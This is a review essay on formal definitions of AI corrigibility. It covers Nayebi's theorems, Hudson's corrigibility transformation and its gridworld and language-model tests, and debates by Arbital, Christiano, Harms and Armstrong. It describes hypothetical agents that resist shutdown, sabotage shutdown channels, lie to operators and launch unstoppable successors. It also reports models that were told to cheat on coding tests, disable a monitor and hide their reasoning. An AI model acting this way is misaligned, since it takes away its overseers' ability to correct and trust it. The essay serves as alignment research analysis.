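Even where the theorem applies, its guarantees are weak. The bound on failure grows by a factor of about 1/γ with each extra round. If γ is 0.02, the bound for three rounds is about 29,000 times the combined error. Nayebi also models the gradual erosion of human oversight with a meter that runs from 0 to 1, and gives an upper bound on the probability that the meter passes a given level. That bound is always at least exp(−1/(2T)) for T rounds, or about 95% for ten rounds.

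### Benefit, and agents that someone has modified

Nayebi uses two cases to show that corrigibility and benefit to the human are logically independent. In the first, an action is worth −2 to the human, shutdown is worth −1, and she approves everything. A corrigible assistant waits for her approval, gets it and acts, so she ends up with −2. In the second, an assistant disables its off switch and immediately does something slightly useful, so it benefits her without being corrigible.

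If the human is vigilant and shutdown is harmless on average, Carey and Everitt's theorem implies that the one-round assistant leaves her no worse off than neutral. The many-round version guarantees almost nothing, because it requires the worst expected task utility in any safe round to be at least B, the highest possible value, and then allows no error.

All of this assumes that the assistant keeps its original utilities. If an attacker can rewrite them, people would like to check what the altered agent will do, but Nayebi proves that no algorithm can decide, for every agent and environment, whether the agent will ever violate corrigibility. Given any computer program, one could build an agent that runs the program and misbehaves if and only if the program halts. An algorithm that could decide whether any agent will misbehave could therefore be used to decide whether any program halts, which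 is known to be impossible.

This is a limit on a universal test, and it also applies to checking ordinary software for bugs. It doesn't prevent anyone from proving that a particular agent is safe.

Nayebi adds that people can test any agent efficiently over a limited number of steps, even while keeping its internal workings private. But the test in the proof runs noisy simulations and passes an agent if its estimated rate of violations is below 1/4. An agent that misbehaves in one run out of ten would usually pass, although under the proposition's definition an agent is safe only if it has no chance of misbehaving.

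### Whether the construction answers the anti-naturality claim

The ranked agent maximises a single number. In one round, U_A gives each history a score, so the agent is VNM-coherent. Over many rounds, it maximises a discounted sum of one scalar reward, which matches the description of the agents ruled out in Proposition 1. Nayebi replies that the gaps between the weights make the safety utilities dominate the bounded task reward, and that this avoids the no-go result. The safety utilities do dominate, but this comes from bounding the task reward and making the other terms larger, all of which a designer could write as one formula.

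The off-switch game also does not include REWIRE. In the example, U_A never exceeds 12, so an agent offered a constant 25 per round would tamper, just as the single-reward agent does. The workshop version adds an auxiliary utility that penalises changes to the agent's values. This penalty helps only if the agent judges tampering by its present utilities, and a single-reward agent that judged tampering that way would have no reason to tamper either.

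Nayebi's construction still provides a short utility function that makes an agent wait for permission, even if the weights vary somewhat. This is a stronger result than the two-line proof about complete histories, because the function doesn't contain a copy of the policy. It is a counterexample to the claim that a coherent agent can accept shutdown only when its rewards balance exactly.

But U₁ rewards the agent for waiting, and the first weight condition requires this reward to outweigh everything the agent could gain by not waiting. The agent would still wait without U₂, U₃ and U₄. U₁ is Turner's "hacky prohibition" expressed as a reward. Writing down a utility function that produces deference is a fair reply to someone who says that no reasonable one does. But it does not remove Yudkowsky's worry about manipulation, since the robot with the boxes always waits and then chooses its words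 to get the reply it prefers.

The theorems also have little bearing on correcting the agent's goals, as opposed to its actions. Nayebi intends the new auxiliary utility to discourage the agent from altering its own values or getting people to alter them. An agent that noticed a mistake in its task utility would therefore be penalized for telling its programmers if that led them to fix it.

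## Hudson's transformation of goals so that they accept updates

Nayebi's theorems are mostly about whether an agent waits for permission, while Hudson's *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) starts with correcting the agent's goal. It treats shutdown as a special case, in which people replace the goal with one of shutting down immediately. Hudson's procedure turns nearly any goal, even a bad one, into one that accepts such changes. Hudson gives the example of a paperclip maximiser that people could stop partway through a takeover by saying "please stop".

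### Which goals count as corrigible

A goal here is a reward function R together with a discount factor γ. Hudson makes the agent's goal part of the state, so that it can change. People send updates through channels the designers chose, such as a button or a code phrase.

Hudson calls a goal corrigible if the optimal actions in each state would be the same even if updates sent through those channels were guaranteed to leave the goal in place. This must hold whichever set of states the guarantee covers.

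Suppose an agent has to cross a small grid. A tile on the direct route sends a shutdown signal half the time, and a button off the route disables the tile. Arriving is worth 10 by the direct route and 9 by way of the button. If the agent has to obey the signal, the direct route is worth 5 on average, so the agent presses the button. If it were sure to keep its goal after the signal, it would take the direct route. The goal is not corrigible, because the agent's best action depends on whether it would keep that goal.

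Hudson defines three related properties:

- A goal is basic if its rewards don't depend on which goal the agent has. Collecting fruit is a basic goal, while keeping one's present goal is not. Only basic goals can be made corrigible.
- A goal is interruptible if it is corrigible and also gives the agent no reason to avoid an override in the middle of an action.
- A goal is recursively corrigible if it is corrigible and any agents it gives a reason to create also have recursively corrigible goals.

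### Building the new goal

The construction starts by letting the agent choose, with each action, whether to accept or refuse any update that arrives through a designated channel while it acts. Refusing carries no penalty, so in the grid the agent now does best under its original goal by going directly and refusing, which is worth 10. It has no reason to give up 1 for the button when it can ignore the signal.

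This agent still resists shutdown, but it now does so only through a single yes-or-no choice. The designers don't have to list every way it might hide a button or mislead an operator to avoid an update, because any method that sets back its goals at all is worse for the agent than refusing.

The next step is to score each action by the value it would have under the original goal if the agent refused updates, even when it accepts them. Going directly then scores 10 in both cases.

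The new goal must also be myopic, meaning that it has a discount factor of 0 and the agent cares only about its immediate score. If the agent cared about later scores, it would have a reason to stay running to collect them. Myopic agents usually perform badly at long tasks, but here each score includes a prediction of the original goal's long-run reward. For example, the agent will fetch a key now to open a door later, because fetching the key has a high predicted value.

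Finally, a small bonus δ breaks the tie in favour of accepting. Let a₀ be an action combined with refusing and a₁ the same action combined with accepting. The new reward is

R_C(s, aᵢ) = Q_G(s, a₀) + δ if i = 1, and Q_G(s, a₀) if i = 0,

where Q_G(s, a₀) is the discounted reward the original goal G could expect after a₀, assuming that the agent goes on to act as well as possible for G. The table uses a bonus of 0.1.

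| Action | Value to the original goal | Score if updates were refused | Score with bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go directly and refuse | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Go directly and accept | 5 | 10 | 10.1 |
| Press the button and refuse | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Press the button and accept | 9 | 9 | 9.1 |

The best action is now to go directly and accept any update. Any positive bonus gives this result, so designers don't have to balance the bonus's size against the value of the task. The agent gets the bonus for being willing to accept an update, even if none arrives, so it gains nothing by provoking one.

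Cruder methods fail in this example. If the designers simply removed the veto, the agent would compare 5 with 9 and press the button. If they gave it a reward of 1 for actually shutting down, going directly and accepting would be worth 5.5, and the agent would still refuse. If they rewarded it with 100, it would have a reason to seek out the tile.

The construction also avoids the coin-toss gamble that defeated the 2015 version of utility indifference. Hudson's agent considers what would happen if it refused the update. Refusing would not change how the coin landed, so an arm that pressed the button after tails would add nothing to the agent's score.

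### What the theorem guarantees

Theorem 3.1 shows that the transformation makes every basic goal corrigible, and that the transformed agent can do the original task equally well until an update signal arrives. One of the agent's optimal policies always accepts updates, otherwise takes the same actions as an optimal policy for the original goal, and earns the same expected reward by the original goal's standard up to the first signal. This second result requires Condition 1, that the rest of the world responds the same way whatever the agent's goal. Hudson expects that breaking this condition would usually favour the new goal, since people may cooperate more readily with a corrigible agent.

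The proof of the first part uses the fact that the scores are calculated assuming the agent refuses updates. Refusing an update leaves the agent's goal in place, so a guarantee that the goal will survive changes none of the scores.

This reasoning holds only if the original goal favours refusing later updates too. Suppose an update would change a robot's goal but also make it faster. The original goal might favour accepting that update, and a route leading to it would score higher if the goal were guaranteed to survive. The best route could then depend on the guarantee, which corrigibility rules out. Hudson (2025) acknowledges that a goal may sometimes favour accepting, and suggests scoring each action by whichever is worth more, accepting or refusing. This keeps the agent's other actions the same but does not remove the dependence.

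The claim that performance doesn't suffer also needs care, because the comparison is with an agent free to refuse updates. Suppose someone offers the warehouse robot a bet that pays its owner 2 if the robot is still running at dawn and costs her 10 if it isn't. The operator is 90% likely to shut it down through the designated button. The bet would be worth 2 if the robot refused the shutdown, so the robot takes it. But the robot will accept the shutdown, so the bet's expected value is 0.1 × 2 − 0.9 × 10 = −8.8. The forum proof about indifference to shutdown had led people to expect bad bets of this kind.

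Hudson separately proves that no other goal would make the agent perform better by the original goal's standard. That comparison assumes that the agent's goal survives every designated update, so it doesn't count losses of this kind.

### Agents that build other agents

A transformed agent could still create a helper that ignores its operators, if an obedient one took more resources to build or was worth less because people might change the helper's goal. Hudson deals with the second reason by extending the agent's veto to cover updates to the agents it creates, and to any that those create in turn. The agent scores its actions as if it refused all these updates, then gets the bonus for accepting them.

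To address the first reason, the designers add a penalty for creating an agent whose goal is not recursively corrigible. The penalty must exceed the most the agent could gain from creating one. If an unstoppable helper is worth 3 more to the agent than the best permitted alternative, a penalty of 4 is enough.

This part of the design again has the problem of relying on a list, because it assumes a known set of actions that create such agents. Hudson notes that if the forbidden helpers are very useful, the agent has a strong reason to find something that does the same job but falls outside the set. Nobody has a general definition of when one agent has created another. The forum version suggests that it may be better to treat this as part of the broader problem of getting agents to avoid drastic and irreversible actions.

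### Tests in gridworlds

In the first experiment, an agent has to pass two tiles that each shut it down with 90% probability. One tile is a designated channel, which the agent can refuse, and the other is not. Each tile has a button that disables it. Hudson wanted the agent to disable the undesignated tile, leave the designated one alone, and accept shutdown if the signal came.

Hudson compared the transformation with four other setups, using 64 training runs for each. Reaching the goal earned 32, and the bonus for accepting an update was 8, which is proportionally much larger than the theory requires. The table gives the percentage of runs in which each behaviour occurred when both tiles were active at the start.

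| Setup | Disabled the designated tile | Refused shutdown | Accepted shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformation | 3.1 | 0 | 89.1 |
| Standard training | 10.9 | 78.1 | 6.3 |
| Reward of 2 for shutting down | 10.9 | 78.1 | 6.3 |
| Reward of 128 for shutting down | 10.9 | 75.0 | 9.4 |
| No ability to refuse | 62.5 | 0 | 0 |

The transformed agents accepted nearly every signal they received, though about a tenth of crossings produce no signal. They reached the goal in every run where they did not accept a signal, and in every run where the designated tile was already disabled. The agents without a veto went out of their way to disable the tile, much as the worked example predicts.

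The reward of 128 should have made agents step back onto the tile until it shut them down, but they didn't learn to do this. This reward therefore performed badly for a different reason than the theory gives, and longer training might have changed the result.

A second experiment tested whether agents would accept a change of goal. Agents earned a reward of 1 for each piece of fruit they picked, ripe or unripe. Picking unripe fruit under supervision had a 90% chance of triggering an update, and accepting it replaced the agent's policy with one that picked only ripe fruit. Over 32 training runs, the transformed agents accepted the update in 95% to 98% of test environments, depending on how much fruit there was. Agents with standard training accepted it in about 5%.

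Agents that could not refuse avoided the supervised fruit. Where fruit was plentiful, they picked an average of 0.33 supervised pieces, compared with 7.82 under standard training. They also gathered less ripe fruit. A large reward for being updated worked about as well as the transformation in those environments, but acceptance fell to 74% where fruit was scarce.

These results show that simple networks can learn the intended behaviour when designers supply the veto and a clean signal. They provide little evidence about whether a more capable agent would find a way to block the signal without penalty, because the grids contain hardly any other means of resistance.

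### A test on language models

The version of *Corrigibility Transformation* accepted at ICML 2026, a machine learning conference, adds an experiment on language models. Hudson gave three models 64 coding problems from ImpossibleBench, a set of tasks in which code that meets the specification can't pass all the tests. In the prompt, Hudson told the models to cheat and warned that a monitor would read their reasoning and block the code if it found an intention to cheat.

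In one condition, the models' goal was to pass the tests without getting caught, and they could switch the monitor off with a command. In the corrigibility condition, Hudson told them to act, in both their reasoning and their output, as though they would disable the monitor, but not to disable it.

| Model | Disabled the monitor, ordinary goal | Disabled it, corrigibility prompt | Hid its reasoning, ordinary goal | Hid it, corrigibility prompt |
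|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2.5 | 87.5% | 3.1% | 46.6% | 0.2% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 32.8% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GLM-5-Turbo | 100% | 0% | 1.7% | 0% |

The models still cheated in 86% to 97% of cases under the corrigibility prompt, so they had not given up on the task. But the prompt told them not to disable the monitor, and most of the fall in the first measure may have occurred because they were following that instruction.

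The change in how much Kimi hid its reasoning is more interesting, because the theory predicts that a model acting as though it could escape oversight without sacrificing anything won't use methods that require a sacrifice. But this change also has a simpler explanation, since the corrigibility prompt replaced the instruction to avoid getting caught, which had given the model its main reason to hide anything. None of the models was trained on transformed rewards, so the experiment doesn't test whether training would instil the new goal.

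### Whether the agent still pursues a goal

The transformed agent is a serious reply to Yudkowsky's claim that corrigibility is anti-natural, because it plans ahead, strictly prefers accepting updates, and gains nothing by causing them. Unlike the robot in the off-switch game, it doesn't have to share its operator's aims.

But the agent does not pursue the original goal in the ordinary sense. In the grid, it knowingly chooses an action worth 5 to that goal over one worth 10. Its score depends on what would have happened if it had refused the update, and it never observes most of those futures. A history-based utility function could represent these choices, but such a function can represent any behaviour. Pursuing a goal usually means acting on a preference over what actually happens, and the transformed goal is not a preference of that kind.

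Hudson proves a result suggesting that interruptible goals cannot avoid this feature. Under a further condition on which actions are available, every interruptible goal is non-consequentialist, meaning that its reward does not depend on what actually follows the action. If it did, a change in what happens after an override could change which action was best. Because the transformed agent disregards what would follow an override, it also has no reason to choose a way of stacking pallets that would be safe to interrupt.

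This theorem supports a version of the anti-naturality claim. In the comments on *Simplifying Corrigibility*, Hudson says a property is "anti-natural" if it can't be straightforwardly captured in a ranking of end states that contain no record of how they came about. By that definition, the transformation makes an anti-natural property achievable, but the property is still anti-natural.

Another commenter there, who uses the word in the broader sense about how minds work, gives "only thinking locally" as an example. A myopic goal sounds very similar. The transformed agent thinks about the distant future when it predicts values, but it must never start to care about that future. Hudson answers in the forum version that myopia is the default at the start of training and that agents have to learn long-term goals. The commenter and Hudson could both be right, since an agent might begin myopic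 and lose the trait as training rewards longer and harder work.

Myopia may also fail if the agent takes the unusual view that its present choice settles what it will choose at every step. Such an agent would refuse shutdown, because refusing loses a bonus of 0.1 now but lets its later selves collect many scores of about 10. Hudson instead assumes causal decision theory, under which an agent considers only what its present action will cause.

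A reader of the forum post objected that language models can already follow other decision theories. Hudson expected training to select against this. If it didn't, he suggested training models on causal reasoning, but he worried that this training would not be robust. The same reader raised Turner's point that trained models may not aim at reward. Hudson agreed, but replied that such models have less reason to resist updates, and that transformed rewards would still reinforce accepting updates with every action.

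### Free sabotage and misleading the operator

With the veto, the agent has no reason to give up value to sabotage the shutdown channel, but it will still do so when the sabotage comes with a gain. Suppose the shortest way across the warehouse happens to cut the shutdown button's cable, and this route is worth 10.2 instead of 10. The robot takes it, even though it would have accepted the signal that the cut cable now blocks. If the two routes were worth the same, it would have no preference between them. Hudson acknowledges in a footnote that the agent might block the channel when doing so loses it nothing, and concludes that designers must ensure that disrupting the channels would lose the agent value. The agent also has no reason to give up any value to repair a broken channel, although the original informal idea of corrigibility includes such repairs.

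Designers must also choose the designated channels carefully, because the agent may resist all the others. In the first gridworld, Hudson counted disabling the undesignated tile as correct behaviour. Such resistance protects the agent from strangers, but if the designated button fails, people may have to pull the plug, which the agent may also resist. In the forum version, Hudson suggests a network of many channels, including a dead man's switch that triggers if something disrupts the others, but admits that the agent would still have an incentive to resist undesignated channels.

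Manipulation is harder to prevent by engineering. The transformed agent has no reason to mislead its operator just to avoid an update, but it keeps every other reason to mislead her that the original goal gave it. Suppose the robot can get more shelf space by telling her that its last shift went well, when it actually broke several crates. The lie would raise the value of its work from 10 to 11 even if it refused all updates, so it lies. She might have corrected its goal if she had known about the crates. The agent still satisfies Hudson's definition, because lying is its best action whether or not its goal would change.

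In the discussion of *Simplifying Corrigibility*, Hudson replied that manipulating programmers is part of safe exploration, the problem of keeping an agent from doing drastic and permanent harm while it learns. Hudson argued that once an agent is indifferent to having its goal changed, a preference against manipulation is no longer anti-natural, so designers can include that preference in the goal they transform. A commenter asked how anyone could tell from the state of the universe in a hundred years whether an AI had manipulated him in 2032. Hudson hoped to rely on low-impact and reversible actions in the meantime, but did not think the tools for this existed yet.

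This division of labour is reasonable if designers can find out that the goal they transformed is faulty. In the warehouse, the lie hides the evidence that would have led the operator to send the update.

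## Whether the intuitive idea has a crisp definition

Hudson treats misleading the operator as a separate problem from corrigibility, but Soares and colleagues hold that an agent that deceives its programmers is not corrigible. Each formal definition keeps some parts of the informal idea and drops others. If one precise concept lies behind the informal one, some of these choices are mistakes. Otherwise, the definitions describe different properties that share a name, and a theorem about one may have little bearing on the rest.

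### A simple core that nobody has written down

Arbital's *Hard problem of corrigibility*, an unsigned wiki entry that Christiano attributes to Yudkowsky, describes what the single concept might be. People who build an AI know that they may have made mistakes, that they may need to correct it, and that letting it do anything large or strange without asking could be dangerous. The hard problem is to build an agent that sees itself the same way. If its calculations give some action an enormous utility, it suspects an error and checks with the programmers. It also doubts its prediction of what they would say, so it lets them look and decide for themselves.

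Ordinary uncertainty about the goal doesn't produce this attitude. Suppose the warehouse robot considers two utility functions equally likely, and one values emptying the warehouse at 1,000 while the other values it at −500. The average is 250, so the robot empties the warehouse. Its designers want it to suspect that both functions are wrong, and that its way of weighing them is wrong too. Adding a third function only produces a new average. A commenter on the entry asked whether the AI would be more careful if it expected a huge loss from missing a small target. It might well be, but only until it became sure where the target was. The objection about fully updated deference would then apply again.

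Arbital suggests that the core may be simple because it doesn't depend on the details of human values. Aliens building an AI would want the same thing, and so would an AI building another AI. An AI might learn the principle by imagining that it is building a sub-AI while prone to various errors, and asking how it would want the sub-AI to behave. This is stronger evidence that the need is universal than that the definition is short, since all builders might want the same long list of properties.

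Turner described a similar idea when he commented on Holtman's safety layer. He was interested in reasoning by which an agent defers to people on the grounds that its own motives may be flawed beyond repair, but he did not know how to begin formalising it. Holtman said he wouldn't know how to formalise humility either, and had worked with indifference instead. He had also found that people used "corrigibility" in so many senses that he tried to avoid the word in later papers.

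Christiano (2017), in a post also called *Corrigibility*, uses the word "in the broadest possible sense". He wants AI systems that help him find and correct his mistakes in building them, stay informed about what they are doing, make better decisions, and keep control of his resources. He doesn't expect anyone to find a specification of this that is both simple and useful to an algorithm, and he doesn't think anyone needs one. He argues that an agent that acts on its overseer's short-term preferences turns off because she wants it off, and that it can predict she doesn't want it to lie to her without a detailed model of her. He puts the odds at "maybe 50–50" that there is a clean concept that people could state in advance and that would matter in analysing AI systems.

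Arbital's entry cautions against relying on a principle that an AI has learned but nobody has formalised. An AI might pass every test while it is less capable than people, then apply the principle in an extreme way once it is more capable. The entry therefore recommends specific safeguards, such as a suspend button, with the learned principle as a second line of defence. Christiano replies that the principle would shape how the AI reasons, rather than act as a rule the AI could later reinterpret. He grants that learned corrigibility would still be vulnerable to failures of learning.

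### One source or a collection

Harms thinks corrigibility is a single concept and tries to describe it in English. He calls an agent corrigible when it robustly acts to empower its principal to freely fix flaws in the agent's structure, thoughts and actions, especially in ways that avoid problems the principal did not foresee. He argues that obedience, honesty towards the principal, caution, low impact and acceptance of shutdown follow from this definition.

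His evidence is a set of short stories about an agent called Cora and her principal, Prince. In one, Cora finds a candle burning in an empty room. Prince can relight a candle but cannot recover the burned wax, so she blows it out and tells him. In another, Prince gets drunk every Friday, which makes him worse at correcting her. She could secretly give him a drug that ends the craving, and she expects he would later approve, but she offers it openly and accepts his refusal.

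The concept also leaves out much that people value. When Prince orders Cora to kill a burglar, she warns him that she could not undo it, suggests disabling the man instead, and obeys when he insists. An agent that refused an order to kick a puppy would be kind but, by this definition, not corrigible. These cases help Harms because they show that he isn't using "corrigible" as a general term of praise.

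He also distinguishes corrigibility from serving the principal's preferences. Suppose an action has a 60% chance of being worth 100 to her and a 40% chance of being an irreversible mistake worth −100, and there is no time to ask. The expected value is 20, so an agent that serves her preferences takes the action. A corrigible agent does nothing unless she has already ordered the action and confirmed that she understands the risk.

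One reader agreed that each property was useful but saw no sign that they formed a single concept. This objection is particularly awkward for Harms because he wants corrigibility to be an AI's only goal, and a loosely defined concept could let in other goals. The reader preferred to start with acceptance of shutdown and fix the gaps one by one. Harms compares this to building an animal by making each organ separately and then joining them.

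The reader also found it more natural to think of corrigibility as something added to another goal, so that a corrigible paperclip maker and a corrigible diamond maker would still behave differently. Harms answered that a fully corrigible agent would have no time or energy left for paperclips, because it could always use them to look for its own flaws or make its reasoning easier to follow. If so, he and the reader mean different things by corrigibility, and only the reader's meaning is close to what Soares and colleagues wanted, an agent that pursues some other goal unless people intervene.

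Harms concedes that an AI trained on his examples would first learn a jumble of separate aims, which would merge into one only with luck. He is also not sure what Cora should do if an intruder holds Prince at gunpoint and makes him order her to shut down so that the intruder can reprogram her. He compares corrigibility to the concept of a lake, which is simple although its boundaries are unclear. This is a fair defence of the concept, but unclear boundaries matter more in a goal than in a word because a capable optimiser may exploit them.

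By contrast, Hudson's *Simplifying Corrigibility* reduces the five shutdown-button desiderata to the second, that the agent does not try to prevent its own shutdown. Once designers have set up a way to order shutdown, the first desideratum follows from the second. The third concerns usefulness, and Hudson thinks it is too strict because people sometimes want an agent to get them to switch it off. The fifth requires only that the agent have some goal.

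The most controversial cut is the fourth requirement, on successors. Hudson agrees that it would be disastrous for a corrigible AI to build an incorrigible one, but considers this a failure of safe exploration, like steering an asteroid into the Earth or starting a nuclear war. Designers could prevent all of these failures with a general preference for reversible, low-impact outcomes.

The minimal version is the easiest to make precise. But an unstoppable successor, unlike an asteroid, can start as a small program that changes very little at first. Launching it is irreversible only because nobody can shut it down, so a rule that favours reversible outcomes would need its own test of whether the successor accepts shutdown.

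### Three ways to define manipulation

A definition of corrigibility that includes manipulation needs a definition of manipulation. Armstrong (2018), in *The limits of corrigibility*, imagines a valet whose elderly billionaire employer wants to look through the family albums before dividing his fortune among his grandnephews, but does not have time for every album.

One approach defines manipulation by its methods, such as lies and threats. Such a list can miss manipulation by a valet who says nothing false. Suppose there are 100 photographs of each of two grandnephews, and each young man looks kind in 60 and unkind in 40. The valet puts ten kind pictures of one and ten unkind pictures of the other on top. This gives the old man a false impression, even though every photograph is genuine.

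Adding "slanted selection" to the list of forbidden methods raises the question of what a fair selection would be. The billionaire says he cares only about kindness, but the valet knows he also values flattery and could coax him into admitting it. Armstrong sees no natural end to the list. If an AI could convince anyone of anything in an hour of gentle, enjoyable conversation, forbidding unpleasant methods would achieve nothing.

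Another approach defines manipulation by its outcome, comparing what a person ends up believing or wanting with what she would have concluded under better conditions. Armstrong thinks strong corrigibility needs such a definition, and that it would require the AI to work out most of what people truly value. But an AI that knew this could pursue those values directly, so corrigibility would add little. He still sees a use for weaker versions while people are building such a system.

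The choice of comparison is also a problem. Suppose the billionaire is becoming senile and wants to decide as he would have in his prime, but has a false picture of what he was like then. The valet could compare the result with what the billionaire would choose now, what he would have chosen in his prime, or what the man he imagines would choose. It is much simpler to compare it with what the billionaire would have thought if the valet had said nothing, but this counts honest and welcome advice as manipulation, as Harms's 2024 formula does.

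In the comments on Armstrong's post, Christiano proposed judging an AI by what it is trying to do. If an AI talks to him in order to make him value something, without his knowledge, it is doing what he would tell it not to do, even if the conversation is pleasant. He would test for this by asking the AI about its purpose and following up with related questions. He thought the AI would then either behave corrigibly or have to tell an elaborate set of lies, with no borderline cases. Armstrong replied that true answers can easily mislead. Asked about its purpose, an AI in the valet's position could truthfully say that it was helping its employer write his will as well as he could.

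Another commenter, Wei Dai, described an AI with no bad intent that openly offers to discuss whether its user should change one of his values. The AI is honest, but it gives too much weight to certain kinds of moral argument, and its efforts to be clear also make it very convincing. The user can question it at length, find nothing wrong, and still adopt a mistaken value. Christiano accepted that this could happen, since people who reflect on their own also make moral errors, and regarded it as a separate problem from corrigibility. His position is consistent, but the user was supposed to correct the AI's errors and now shares one of them.

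### Behaviour, incentive and intent

Definitions of corrigibility as a whole divide in a similar way. Non-obstruction and shutdown instructability concern behaviour and its results. They are easier to test, but an agent that behaves well in every test may not have had a good opportunity to resist. Carey and Everitt's obedience condition reduces this problem because it also covers requests that never arrive.

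Utility indifference and Hudson's formal definition concern incentives, meaning whether the agent could better achieve its goal by resisting or provoking correction. One can determine this before the agent acts, but only by assuming that it has a known goal and pursues it well. An agent that resists out of a habit picked up in training may have no such incentive. Looking only at incentives also misses harm that the agent causes for other reasons, as with Carey and Everitt's flattering chatbot.

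Rohin Shah gave Armstrong an example in which corrigibility depends on the AI's intent. An AI is advising a billionaire on charities and persuades him to focus on administrative costs. If it does this because costs make charities easier for it to compare, Shah calls it incorrigible. If it does this because it noticed that he is frugal, Shah calls it corrigible, though it would ideally tell him about the other options. The advice and its effect are the same in both cases, so a definition based on behaviour in that conversation can't distinguish them. Shah conceded that nobody has a good definition of an AI's motivation or a good way to test for bad motivation, but thought the problem looked tractable.

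### What has to stop, and who may stop it

Even "shutdown" becomes unclear once an agent has delegated its work. Suppose the warehouse robot has started a stock-counting program, placed a nightly order with a supplier and hired a human courier, and then the operator presses the shutdown button. If shutdown means the robot's own software halts, the stock-counting program keeps running. If it also covers agents the robot has created, the program stops, but it is unclear whether the order and the courier count. Shutdown can't mean ending the robot's influence, because the shelves stay where it put them, and moving them back would take more work.

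Harms admits that nobody can fully undo any action, so he treats correction as a matter of degree. In his example, Prince tells Cora, an AI agent, to shut down while she is painting his car, and she asks whether to stop at once or put the paint away first. Asking is sensible if there is time, but the meaning of shutdown then depends on their conversation, while the theorems require it to be a fixed state.

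The intuitive idea also leaves unclear who should be able to correct the agent. Soares and colleagues say the programmers, while other writers say the user or the principal. In one of Harms's stories, Cora answers to both Prince and his friend Harry. When Harry tells her to stop listening to Prince, she refuses. He then orders her to shut down so that he can change her, and she shouts to wake Prince before she obeys. Someone with the same general idea of corrigibility could reasonably want her to refuse the second order too.

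A commenter on Christiano's post pointed out that an AI enforcing a treaty between two parties cannot be open to correction by either of them. A court could have the power to correct the AI instead, but then someone must decide how to set up the court.

The same problem arises with one person over time. Wei Dai asked whether an AI should answer to its user as he was at the start or as he is now. Christiano chose the present user. Wei Dai worried that the AI could then shift the views it is supposed to follow, so small errors in how it influences the user could add up to a large change in his values.

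### The definitions compared

The table applies nine definitions to the same five agents:

- **Indispensable:** its way of working leaves the operator worse off than if she had never had it, and shutting it down would be worse still. It did not do this to avoid shutdown, and it would obey an order to stop.
- **Seeks correction:** it talks her into a correction or shutdown she would not have chosen, because it gains by this. She loses nothing.
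- **Successor:** it launches a helper that ignores shutdown orders, because the helper is useful for its task, and then obeys such an order itself.
- **Harmful:** it does more harm than good overall, but it shuts down when told to.
- **Persuasive:** it changes her mind about what she wants, using sound arguments that she is glad to have heard and that have nothing to do with correcting it.

"Allows" means an agent can do this and still meet the definition. For Turner's measure, it means the agent's score does not fall. An asterisk marks an entry inferred from the definition because its author does not discuss the case.

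| Definition | Indispensable | Seeks correction | Successor | Harmful | Persuasive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four informal criteria of 2015 | Unclear* | Excludes if it manipulates her | Excludes | Allows* | Allows* |
| Five shutdown-button desiderata | Allows* | Excludes | Excludes | Allows* | Allows* |
| Hudson's minimal version | Allows* | Allows | Allows | Allows | Allows* |
| Strict corrigibility under both defaults | Allows* | Excludes | Allows* | Allows* | Allows* |
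| POST with Neutrality+ | Allows* | Excludes if persuading her lowers its utility at every length | Allows if useful enough at every length | Allows* | Allows* |
| Non-obstruction | Excludes* | Allows* | Excludes if it leaves her worse off* | Excludes | Can exclude |
| Shutdown instructability | Excludes* | Allows* | Excludes | Excludes* | Allows* |
| Policy-modification corrigibility | Allows* | Allows* | Allows* | Allows | Allows |
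| Hudson's corrigible goal | Allows* | Excludes* | Allows, but the recursive version excludes | Allows | Allows* |

The two definitions based on outcomes for the operator, non-obstruction and shutdown instructability, exclude the indispensable agent and allow the one that seeks correction. Most of the definitions based on incentives or preferences do the reverse. Designers could require an agent to satisfy one definition of each kind. That would be a good definition, but it would be a list of requirements, as the reader who disagreed with Harms would expect.

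The near-agreement in the last column is misleading. Most entries would stay the same if the agent used a slanted selection of true facts instead of sound arguments, because most of these definitions don't cover persuasion on other subjects. The informal criteria distinguish good arguments from manipulation, but they rely on the word "manipulate" without defining it.

### Not found, or not there to find

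None of these definitions matches the informal idea in every case, but that doesn't prove that no definition could. How strongly the failures suggest that none exists depends on how hard people have looked. Harms said in an interview with Robert Wiblin that effectively nobody works on corrigibility full-time, and the minus-sign error in Harms's formula went unnoticed for about a year. The failures so far are therefore fairly weak evidence that the problem is impossible, and somewhat better evidence that the obvious approaches don't work.

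A short definition would be strong evidence that corrigibility is a single concept if it correctly classified cases its author had not considered when writing it. Fitting the five agents above would be much weaker evidence, because anyone could now write a definition to fit them.

To show that corrigibility has no definition, one could find a few conditions that nearly everyone accepts as part of it and prove that no property satisfies them all. Another counterexample to a proposed definition would not be enough. If Armstrong's argument about human values is right, a correct definition of manipulation may exist, but it would be about as complicated as human values, and corrigibility would not have the compact core that some hope for.

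People's judgements are evidence too. Harms asks his readers whether they could predict Cora's response to a new situation, and whether others who claim to understand corrigibility would agree with their prediction. Researchers could test this by having people judge unfamiliar cases separately. Close agreement would suggest a shared concept, even if nobody could define it. If the answers fell into a few consistent groups, the word would probably cover several concepts, each of which might have its own crisp definition.

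Researchers could test Harms's claim more directly by training a model to obey its principal and accept shutdown, without giving it any examples of reporting a broken button or checking that its successors are corrigible. If it did these things anyway, the properties would probably have a common source, at least for that kind of model. If it had to be trained on each one, they would look more like a collection of separate properties.
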